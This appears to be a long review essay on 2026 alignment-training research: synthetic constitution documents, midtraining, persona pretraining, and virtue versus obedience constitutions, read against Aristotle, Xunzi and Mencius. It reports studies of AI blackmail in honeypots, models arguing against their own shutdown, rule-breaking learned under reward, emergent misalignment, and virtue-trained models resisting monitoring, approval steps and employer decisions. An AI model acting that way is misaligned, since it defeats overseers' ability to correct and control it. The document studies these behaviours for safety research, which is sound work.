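Kutasov and colleagues tried training on synthetic documents. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted documents for each subtype. Another copy of Claude checked every draft against the constitution and rewrote it, and a final step scored the results and discarded the poor ones. Some documents criticised the constitution. The most effective documents either resembled ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

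Models also learned the content better from documents than from conversations. When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, models trained on the conversations recalled less of the constitution and invented more. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and that a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

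They also added stories. In a first experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act as the constitution describes significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. A later set of about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary conversations with users, narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection that emphasised such stories, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

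Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the stories worked because they showed good reasoning, because they showed psychological health, or because they made kind AIs seem more normal. Their first experiment compared training on the stories with no document training, so the effect of admirable AIs is hard to separate from the effect of more text. Equally long stories about unremarkable AIs would be a better comparison.

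The researchers also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Models that recalled more of it gave better answers about values and blackmailed less often. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and training on more text could improve recall and conduct separately, so the correlation is only moderate evidence against that worry.

The models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think". This gap remained after training on excellent answers in the assistant's own voice, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model had not fully attached itself to the character of Claude. The result suggests that a learner can know a good deal about a character's values without giving them as its own.

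### After reinforcement learning

To test whether these gains last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three first trained on constitutional documents. Of these, one then trained on the same general data, one on careful answers to harmful requests, and one on answers about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless conduct. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout this training, both in avoiding misconduct and in acting admirably.

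This was an easy test because the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Later work with a smaller model, discussed below, supports their caution.

Another experiment left the harmful user requests in training tasks unchanged and added only more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools, which were never useful. Mixing these tasks with the plain conversations still made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypots. The similarity baseline explains this result well, because the honeypots also include tools and elaborate instructions. The result also shows that variety can help without added reasons.

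Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on dilemmas nearly identical to the test, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of training on reasons. The later models were not, but their training data improved in several ways at once, so their scores don't isolate that effect either.

### Reasons, or better data?

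Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense. But the answers with more reasoning also differed from the rest in several other ways, some of which could explain much of the result.

One problem with the comparison is how the answers were selected. The 10,000 plain answers came from cases in which the model had already behaved well. If it misbehaved every time in some dilemma, that dilemma dropped out of the training data, so the model got no training on the cases it handled worst. The added instructions probably led it to behave well in more of the hard cases, which could then stay in. Kutasov and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 answers in each set and found similar results, but the sets could still have differed in difficulty.

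Another is surprise. As in the toy model of training, an answer that is already likely leaves little to correct, so a model learns little from its own ordinary answers. Kutasov and colleagues used this effect deliberately. During training, they put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of very well-behaved answers, and misbehaviour fell further, although the instruction added no reasons. The instruction makes good conduct less expected, so the model learns more from those answers, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting.

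Leaving out the final rewrite of the advice raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, but this does not isolate the effect of reasons. The unrewritten answers were also advice, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and advice about a dilemma nearly always includes some reasons. The rewrite improved the existing reasoning and brought it closer to the constitution. Rewriting the users' messages made almost no difference, so the quality of the answers mattered much more than the polish of the questions.

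The ablation does weaken one rival explanation, subliminal learning. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice and was trained on it, so the constitution's effect on the model that wrote the advice might have passed to the model trained on it in this way. But the unrewritten answers came from the same model under similar instructions, and training on them had little effect.

Smaller experiments allow closer control. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that put the final result in a box, then asked it about other things, such as gifts. It boxed 10.3% of these answers. When every training answer began with a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. It stayed that high when they excluded the boxed result from the training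 signal, so the model did not need direct practice in producing the box.

The control weakens this result as evidence for training on reasons. A sentence that had nothing to do with boxing, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," raised the figure to 62.5%. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, from 21.5% upwards, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why any of them worked. The sentence about boxes is also a general rule about what the model always does, and gives no reason for doing it.

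One experiment tested real explanations, using concern for animals as the value. A stronger model made the moral reasons explicit in one set of answers. In another set, it kept the practical recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with ordinary ones, such as convenience. Models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals on new questions. But the score measured how much concern an answer expressed, and the replacement had removed those expressions from the training data, so the similarity baseline predicts the same result.

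The same method also strengthened an unwanted disposition. A model trained on explicit reasons for keeping itself running argued against its own shutdown more strongly than models trained on weaker versions. Explanations written by GPT-4.1 taught both traits more strongly than explanations written by the small model itself, but also reduced its accuracy on difficult science questions more.

The most direct comparison of reasons found that they made almost no difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, wrote three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's freely available model with 20 billion weights. All three contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. One gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the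 first four rules from the interests of the United States. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The models learned their reasons well enough to repeat them. When asked to explain a choice, one cited its constitution and another cited American interests. But the models did not differ consistently in harmfulness, honesty or cheating. When later training rewarded breaking the rules, every model that received it learned to break them. Those rewarded for answering harmful requests usually argued that their rules did not cover the case, whichever reasons they had learned.

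This is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes a rule generalize, but weaker evidence against the idea that good explanations do. Khursheed and colleagues started from a single model and trained it only once on each constitution, and American advantage is a strange reason for honesty. All three resulting models had also practised considering their rules before answering. And a model trained on a vast body of human writing has already learned many reasons for avoiding harm, even if its constitution leaves them out.

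Researchers could separate the effect of reasons from the effect of good writing by training models on dilemmas in which blackmail would both expose someone's private life and defeat human oversight. The training answers would all be refusals of the same length, and only their explanations would differ. A model from a different family would write the answers, which would largely rule out hidden transfer. The trained models would then face new cases that involve only one of the two concerns, such as leaking a medical record or deleting a log that people use to check the AI.

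| Explanation in the training answers | Expected if the reasons matter | Expected if careful writing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail violates his privacy | Most improvement in the privacy cases | Equal improvement in both |
| Blackmail defeats human oversight | Most improvement in the oversight cases | Equal improvement in both |
| Both facts mentioned, neither used as a reason | Little improvement | Some improvement, if the writing is as careful |
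| Good ethical reasoning copied from an unrelated case | Little improvement | Equal improvement in both |

The third version is included because the word "privacy" alone might make a model more careful about privacy. The researchers would also have to check that all four kinds of answer were about equally predictable for the starting model. Running the experiment twice, once with a narrow set of dilemmas and once with a varied set, would show how much variety adds.

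Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is a mixture of causes. Selection and surprise probably account for part of the difference between 15% and 3%, but they explain less well why advice about power grids should affect blackmail. The two situations share a way of weighing a goal against honesty and oversight, and the advice puts that into words.

### Aristotle's "because", Xunzi's teacher and the exemplars

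On the mechanical reading of Aristotle, 10,000 right decisions in nearly identical circumstances should have produced at least a firm habit of making them, but they did not. The cognitive reading fits this result better. Aristotle required a just person to choose the just act for its own sake, and an assistant that never considers blackmail has not chosen against it. The answers with fuller reasoning show the assistant choosing, so they are closer to what he meant by practice.

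The advice data are harder for Aristotle to explain. He thought that theory does nothing for people who lack good habits, and the model giving advice never has to resist a temptation of its own. On the Buddhist accounts, thinking counts as practice, so deliberation alone should be able to change conduct. After the advice training, Claude Sonnet 4 went through its options in the blackmail test one at a time and considered what each would do to the people involved, much as the Buddha told Rāhula to do before acting.

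A defender of Aristotle could point out that Claude Sonnet 4 had already gone through a great deal of training in good conduct, so it resembled the well-brought-up students for whom Aristotle thought explanations were useful. This is a fair reply. If it is right, the same advice should do much less for a base model that has had no such training, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test that.

The model trained on the constitutional documents before it learned to chat, following the order Xunzi recommended, with the classics before ritual. The success of this training supports his view that texts can prepare a learner for practice. But these experiments didn't compare the effects of the same explanations given before and after practice, so Aristotle's claim that explanations work better afterwards remains open.

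Xunzi also insisted on a teacher, and the final rewrite partly fills that role. The model learned little from uncorrected drafts but a lot from drafts revised with the text at hand. The comparison is limited because Xunzi's student hears the correction and can ask about it, whereas the model is shown only the corrected answer. Confucius held that approval is worth having only from people who are good themselves. This fits the poor results with the reward model, which Kutasov and colleagues think could not recognise good behaviour in such dilemmas.

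The stories resemble the Confucian use of exemplars, but a story that narrates a character's thinking also shows the judgment behind the act. Han Feizi might have welcomed this improvement, since Zikuai copied what the sages did without understanding when it was right. Stories about ordinary difficult conversations reduced blackmail, which fits Xunzi's belief that small courtesies build an attitude that shows in serious matters. The persona selection model also predicts this result, since such stories make a decent AI character more probable in general.

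Mencius best explains the failure with the three constitutions. He expected explanations to work when they start from a response the learner already has. Before its training, gpt-oss-20b rarely preferred American companies, so the third constitution based honesty and avoiding harm on a preference the model had only just acquired. Claude's constitution appeals to honesty and care for people, which earlier training had already encouraged. If Mencius is right, a constitution that based the same five rules on harm to people should do better than the one based on American interests.

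Kutasov and colleagues found that combining principles with demonstrations worked best, and that the gains from documents, reasoned answers and varied reinforcement learning were cumulative. This is a problem for any theory that says repeating the right act is enough to form character. It is less of a problem for the ancient authors, because hardly any of them held such a theory.

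## Documents and stories learned before practice

When Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution, it also changed other parts of the training. Other researchers have kept the later practice the same and varied only the text the model was trained on first. Their experiments bear on whether practice develops something already in the learner, as Mencius thought, or builds character from a bare capacity to learn, as Xunzi thought.

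### The same practice after different reading

A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents explaining a spec, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behavior it describes. The first step is called midtraining because it comes after most of pretraining and before fine-tuning. Without either step, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68% of trials on a test of harmful actions by AI agents. Fine-tuning alone, on about 10,000 good examples, reduced this to 48%. Midtraining followed by the same fine-tuning reduced it to 5%.

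Li and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which they trained two models on different sets of documents. One set connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and the other connected it with America. They then fine-tuned both models on the same answers favouring cream cheese, and tested whether the models had come to favour affordable things or American things in general.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this on six models. Documents about America might make a model more pro-American without any cheese, so they calculated how much the combination added beyond its parts:

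added effect = (documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

The added effect of the reading was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. For a Llama model, it was +0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while for Mistral's Nemo it was +0.01 and +0.20. The reading sometimes changes what a model learns from the same practice, but nobody can yet predict for which models or values.

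A second toy experiment gave clearer results. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One model read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Another read about clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work and never mentions price. Both then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the cheapest crew was always the one the charter favoured. When the two rules led to different choices, the first model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time and the second followed the charter 90% of the time. The models resemble Aristotle's two kinds of soldier, who behaved differently only when the enemy outnumbered them.

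The similarity baseline can explain much of this, because many of the documents narrate clerks choosing crews. It is less able to explain compliance with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, reading the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the benefit of reading came from examples in the text.

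The reading was also easy to override. Changing 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) to favour the cheapest crew cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. In the opposite experiment, the model that had read about cheap crews chose them 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The 2% of assignments in which the rules conflicted outweighed documents containing 190 million tokens. The other 98% fitted both rules, so they gave no evidence about which was right. The persona selection model's formula shows how a few conflicting assignments could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents leave the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of a clerk who follows the charter over one who cares about price. Either clerk would make the ambiguous assignments, so thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If a conflicting assignment is ten times as likely to come from the clerk who cares about price, two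 of them bring the odds to 99 to 100.

This still counts against Xunzi's claim that long accumulation sets character like bent wood. After the reversal, the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, much like Aristotle's patients who listen to the doctor but don't follow the advice. The documents protected better against harmful actions in the agent test. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples were contrary, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31% of trials if it had been trained on the model spec documents and in 65% if it had not.

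### How pretraining text portrays AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in models' pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well or badly. For another, they removed documents that discuss AI or portray other intelligent non-humans as evil, about 9% of the pretraining text. They then trained all the models in the same way to act as assistants.

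In the test, each model chose between a good and a bad action in situations involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows results when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Bad choices before assistant training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text without the discussion of AI | 31% | 28% |
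| Added bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Added bad AIs, only at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Added good AIs, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Added good AIs, only at the very end | 1% | 9% |

The documents about good AIs had a large effect that survived the later training, but they closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues generated them from the test questions, producing about 2,800 documents showing the good choice for each question. On 1,503 other questions, for which they generated no documents, bad choices still fell from 40% to 6% before assistant training. These questions had the same format and covered similar dangers, so the similarity baseline explains much of this drop too. On broader personality tests, most of the differences disappeared after assistant training.

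Stories did much worse than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers tried public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, and new stories about a virtuous character. The researchers suggest that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that models of this size could not apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. Anthropic's stories about ordinary conversations did reduce blackmail, but in more capable models that had also trained on other documents about the constitution.

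The strangest figure in the table is the 21% for the model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining, which ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary web text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports something similar. The company trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The model trained on documents about good AIs still did best on the multiple-choice questions. But in more realistic conversations, documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects, and models trained on either did at least as well as one trained on neither. When the model acted as an agent, the documents made no significant difference on average.

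OpenAI suggests that the documents made questions of good and bad AI conduct more salient to the model, whether they portrayed good conduct or bad. That would also explain the 21%, since assistant training could then build on a clearer distinction between the two. This explanation fits poorly with the Confucian picture of people bending to example like grass in the wind. Confucius does say in the *Analects* that he can learn from bad companions by correcting their faults in himself, but only a learner who already prefers the good can use a bad example that way.

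### Whether the earliest reading matters most

The table gives little support to Aristotle's emphasis on early habits, because documents about good AIs worked as well when used only at the very end of pretraining as when used throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found otherwise with a different kind of text. They inserted a comment, 53 tokens long on average, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, the future assistant judges the passage in the first person by the standards of a constitution. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage.

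On moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, the model trained on the comments early made the bad choice 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them late. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late model and a model trained without comments ranked learning and creativity highest. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping a model resist users who try to trick it into giving harmful answers.

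Early reading gave an advantage on the dilemmas only when the later fine-tuning used answers in the same reflective voice, a step Minder and colleagues call binding the persona to the assistant. Smaller models trained on third-person comments or plain summaries followed the constitution little better than those trained with no comments. The models benefited from text in which they practised judging as the character they would later become. Aristotle would call this habituation more readily than reading, and the Buddhists certainly would, because they regard thinking as practice.

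Other work on timing is mixed. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that learned to reflect on safety only after pretraining with models that also learned it during pretraining. It found that deliberately harmful fine-tuning erased the habit quickly in the first group and less easily in the second, although the second group had also had more practice. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared starting safety training at the beginning of pretraining with starting after 20% or 60% of it. The later starts often produced the safest models in ordinary use, while the earliest start made models easier to steer towards safe answers. It seems that early training can matter a great deal for a model's values, but starting earlier is not always better.

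### Villains among a million web pages

If pretraining supplies good characters for later training to bring out, it also supplies bad ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the bad ones in four freely available models. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and others on sound advice. After fine-tuning on the harmful advice, 17–35% of each model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

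They then compared the copies using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of text. The harmful advice had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

The researchers strengthened 126 features one at a time in the well-behaved copies to find out which could cause misalignment. About a fifth produced misaligned answers, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The "evil mode" feature, already present in Gemma 3 27B, had the strongest effect and made 62% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning the same model on thousands of harmful examples made at most 35% misaligned.

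For 23 of these features, Vetter and colleagues found which of one million web documents activated each one most. These documents often featured villains, many of them on fan pages about fictional characters, and stories of domination and harmful agency, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes. Some features responded to a tone, such as mockery, on almost any subject. The makers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the million documents are a substitute for it. The method also cannot show that the models learned the features from these texts, only that the texts activate them.

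Surprisingly, when the researchers fine-tuned models on 500 or 1,000 of the human-written documents themselves, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of answers were incoherent. They then had another model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these pairs made about 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4% for pairs based on random documents. A possible reason is that the assistant does not take on a villain's character from a story until the model is trained to give the villain's words as the assistant's answers. This would match what Minder and colleagues found for good values, though some other property of model-written text may also matter.

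### Does pretraining supply sprouts?

Mencius would expect a model to have moral sprouts before anyone trains it to behave well, and there is some evidence that models do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it examined already represented five kinds of moral concern separately, and that later training rearranged this structure but did not create it. However, a model can represent a moral concern without acting on it.

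Models learn to represent bad character at least as early as one could expect them to represent good character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined a model at 17 points in its pretraining. After 0.22% of it they could already find a direction in the activations for an evil character, and adding that direction to the finished assistant still made its answers more evil. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. However, they found the evil direction by subtracting activations for harmless text from activations for evil text, so the reverse direction leads towards harmlessness. The model therefore learns the distinction between evil and harmless early, and later training can use either side of it.

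This seems closer to the view of Mencius's opponent Gaozi than to that of Mencius himself. Gaozi compared human nature to water that flows east or west, depending on where someone opens a channel. Mencius replied that water can flow either way, but it does run downhill. For models, the corresponding claim is that the same amount of training moves them further towards good conduct than towards bad.

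The figures from Tice and colleagues lean that way. The model started with 45% bad choices. Adding documents about good AIs throughout pretraining lowered that rate by 36 points, while adding documents about bad AIs raised it by 6. When the documents were added at the very end, the changes were 44 points down and 29 up. Removing the discussion of AI also improved the choices, as if that discussion had been cutting the shoots on Ox Mountain. But ordinary web text already describes many dangerous AIs, so documents about more of them would have taught the model less that was new. A fairer test would give equal amounts of both kinds of document to models that had read nothing about AI.

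Even a clear slope would not confirm Mencius's theory, because his sprouts are inborn and a model learned every decent response it has. His defender could say that human writing carries the sprouts of its writers. The slope would then be evidence about those writers, and a developer could reverse it by training the model on different books.

Xunzi is right about where a base model's character comes from, since all of it is accumulated custom. But he gives little weight to the starting point, and identical assistant training left two models with different starting points making bad choices 34% and 9% of the time. Mencius better predicts this dependence on the starting point.

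Aristotle's idea of upbringing fits both facts, because an upbringing is learned and still limits what later teaching can do. But he thought an upbringing also trains likes and dislikes, whereas ordinary pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting the hero's next line and the villain's. The first-person comments that Minder and colleagues inserted are closer to what he meant, because they add a consistent judgment on what the model reads.

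## Training towards virtue, duty, good consequences or obedience

Developers who want a model to judge by a consistent standard also have to choose the standard. A model can refuse to help with harassment because harassment is unjust, breaks a duty, does more harm than good, or goes against the wishes of the people in charge. If only the act matters in training, models trained to refuse for any one of these reasons should end up much the same.

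Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, compared training towards virtue, duty, good consequences and obedience. They also looked for what they call *emergent alignment*, the spread of good conduct from a narrow set of training examples to other areas. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

### The same refusals for four reasons

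The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and trained it to be helpful but gave it no safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models help with things like cybercrime and misinformation.

They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. The virtue constitution follows Aristotle's *Ethics*. The duty constitution follows Kant and forbids some acts regardless of their results. The consequences constitution follows Bentham and Mill and judges acts only by their results. The obedience constitution draws on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics* and tells the assistant to leave the choice of goals to humans.

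They made the safety examples in three steps:

1. The helpful model answered a harmful request, such as one for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation.
2. A much larger model criticised the answer by the standards of one constitution and rewrote it, over three rounds.
3. The small model trained on the original request paired with the final rewrite.

In all four rewrites about the co-worker, the assistant refuses. Its reason is the co-worker's dignity in the duty version, damage to the team in the consequences version, its own honesty and integrity in the virtue version, and workplace harmony in the obedience version.

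Each model trained on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow ones. The researchers wanted to test the narrow models on a category missing from their training, so they removed anything about chemical or biological harm from the harassment set and checked that the illegal acts set contained no misinformation.

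| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment only, all requests | Illegal acts only, all requests | Harassment only, chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequences | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Obedience | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

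The figures are rates of harmful answers. Before safety training, the rate was 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation, so the training generalized substantially to both missing categories.

The similarity baseline can explain much of this. Training and testing used the same format (a short harmful request) and called for the same act (a refusal), and only the subject changed. Protection also weakened as the subject moved further from the one used in training. The models trained on harassment gave harmful answers to between 1% and 17% of harassment requests, but to at least 32% of chemical and biological ones. The study did not include a model trained on plain refusals with no ethical theory behind them, which would have shown how much the constitutions added.

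The ranking of the constitutions changed with the test. The virtue constitution was safest after broad training, with duty and consequences roughly level behind it. After training on harassment alone, the consequences constitution was safest. On misinformation, the three did about equally well after broad training, but the consequences constitution did clearly worse than the other two after training on illegal acts alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should not choose a constitution only by its results on familiar cases. That advice is sensible, but the changes in which constitution ranked first are weak evidence for it, because each figure comes from a single trained model and the significance tests treat five answers to the same request as independent. The obedience constitution's ranking was more consistent, since it came last or joint last in every column.

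### Agreement with ethical theories

All four constitutions include instructions to refuse harmful requests, so they may only have made the models better behaved in general. To check, the researchers asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements typical of a believer in duty, a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist or someone who defers to authority.

The models trained only on harassment had learned different theories. The one trained on consequences agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements and 32% of the duty statements. The one trained on duty agreed with 35% of the utilitarian statements and 96% of the duty statements. The starting model had agreed with 61% and 63%, respectively.

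To measure how specific each change was, the researchers took the change in agreement with a model's own theory and subtracted the average change for the other three:

$$V = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \text{average of the other three } \Delta$$

After broad training on consequences, agreement with utilitarian statements rose by 21 points, while agreement with the other three kinds fell by 50, 21 and 13.3 points, an average of 28.1. Adding the rise to the average fall gives a score of about 49. The narrow models scored 34 on average for consequences and 37.5 for duty, but about 3 for virtue and 4 for obedience. Agreement with virtue statements had little room to rise, because the starting model already agreed with 93% of them.

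The training answers make these results less surprising. The duty refusal about the co-worker ends with the claim that actions are right because they conform to moral norms, whatever their outcomes. One of the test statements is that some duties hold "regardless of the consequences". The model had practised stating the doctrine, so the test shows that a doctrine learned while refusing harassment also appears in answers about ethics in general. It doesn't show that the model would act on the doctrine in a hard case.

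Del Pinal and colleagues take the results as support for the persona selection model, since each constitution seems to bring out a distinct character. Other explanations of why narrow training has broad effects remain possible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

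They also suggest that a moral outlook should spread more reliably if pretraining has already given the model a clear picture of it. Mencius would expect something similar. On that view, virtue should have spread best. It spread best after training on illegal acts, but not after training on harassment.

### Virtue against obedience

The choice between ethical and obedient AI is also debated more widely, and Forethought's *The Importance of AI Character* argues that it will have a large effect on society. A companion study, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026), tested the downsides of each choice. It used the virtue and obedience constitutions again, along with a generic one that asks for helpful and harmless answers.

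Their new measure was a set of 779 statements about power, wealth, self-improvement, human oversight and deference. They call the autonomous answers risky because a very capable AI with such views would be harder to control. The measure is broad, and its risky answers include wanting to be more creative and disagreeing that medical professionals usually know best about medical matters.

The clearest experiment started with a Mistral-7B model trained on the generic constitution and trained it further on sets of 500 or 1,000 examples. Half of each set was ordinary helpful answers, a quarter was refusals of harmful requests, and a quarter was answers to questions about autonomy.

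| Constitution behind the added examples | Autonomous answers at 0, 500 and 1,000 examples | Harmful answers at 0, 500 and 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 32.3%, 51.3%, 52.9% | 3.8%, 9.6%, 6.2% |
| Obedience | 32.3%, 21.7%, 14.6% | 3.8%, 26.2%, 21.7% |
| Generic | 32.3%, 36.7%, 36.6% | 3.8%, 3.3%, 3.8% |

Virtue training made the model's answers more autonomous with no lasting loss of general safety, while obedience training made them less autonomous and did cause a lasting loss. Del Pinal and colleagues plausibly argue that obedience training reduced safety because a model that defers to humans against its own judgment will also defer to humans who want to do harm.

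However, the added examples taught the autonomy answers fairly directly. One training question is whether the model would say it is happy for humans to monitor its every move. In the virtue answer, the model declines because extensive monitoring would undermine its integrity and excellence, while in the obedience answer it welcomes the monitoring. The similarity baseline predicts that models trained on such answers will give more of them.

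Models trained only on refusals of harmful requests give a better test of whether the effects of training spread beyond the trained cases. After 1,000 examples, half of them refusals, the virtue model gave autonomous answers to 47.9% of the statements and the obedience model to 18.7%. Both had refused the same requests in training, so the reasons for refusing strongly affected what the models said about themselves. The three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, which gave different reasons for the same rules, had no such effect on conduct. The results may differ because the virtue and obedience constitutions also differ on what an assistant should do.

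The virtue model's rate of autonomous answers fell with more training of this kind, from 53.9% with 240 additional examples to 53.4% with 500 and 48.8% with 1,000. The helpful model, before training on any constitution, had answered 64.7% of the statements autonomously, so virtue training reduced the rate.

### How much of the autonomy comes from virtue

A model's answers about itself are poor evidence of how it will act. The original Mistral-7B model agreed with 93% of the virtue statements but gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour, using two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large (123 billion weights).

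In one test, a user presses the model over up to ten messages to give up some power or independence. For example, a model checks legal documents for a law firm without human approval, and a junior partner proposes that a person approve each decision. The virtue-trained Qwen model argued, bargained and finally answered "No" when asked whether it would comply.

In another test, the model reads in its email that its employer will replace it, restrict it or change its plans. In a third, managers have overruled the employer's own expert, who warned that a course of action is unlawful or unsafe, and the model has to decide whether to issue the approval.

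The table compares the models trained on virtue and obedience with a control trained only on helpful answers. The Qwen figures are for models trained on 2,000 examples.

| Test | Qwen: helpful only | Qwen: virtue | Qwen: obedience | Mistral Large: helpful only | Mistral Large: virtue | Mistral Large: obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous answers to statements | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 35.6% |
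| Acts against the employer's decision | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Resistance under pressure, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 | – | – | – |
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 11.1% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 35.0% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Approves the harmful action | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

The virtue models always resisted more than the obedience models, mostly because obedience training lowered resistance. Compared with the helpful-only control, virtue training usually left resistance the same or lowered it. The virtue model resisted more than the control only under persistent pressure from a user. The study's title therefore overstates these results. The harmful effect of obedience training is much clearer on Qwen, where the obedience model approved the harmful action more than three times as often as a model with no constitution.

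The virtue constitution also calls for autonomy. It directs the assistant to evaluate every instruction and makes the assistant's own rational flourishing its ultimate good. It treats helping people as commendable only insofar as doing so exercises the assistant's virtues. Aristotle did think that a virtuous person chooses for himself, but he also thought that justice concerns other people's good, and the constitution could have given that more weight.

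The researchers answered this objection with a minimal constitution of ten versions of the instruction "Be virtuous". When an employer introduced an approval step, the Qwen model trained this way objected in 25.4% of trials, compared with 36.0% for the full virtue constitution, 42.1% for the helpful-only control and 13.8% for the model trained towards obedience. So some of the resistance under the full constitution came from its articles about autonomy. The model trained on the minimal constitution approved the harmful action in 8.7% of trials, about as rarely as the model trained on the full one.

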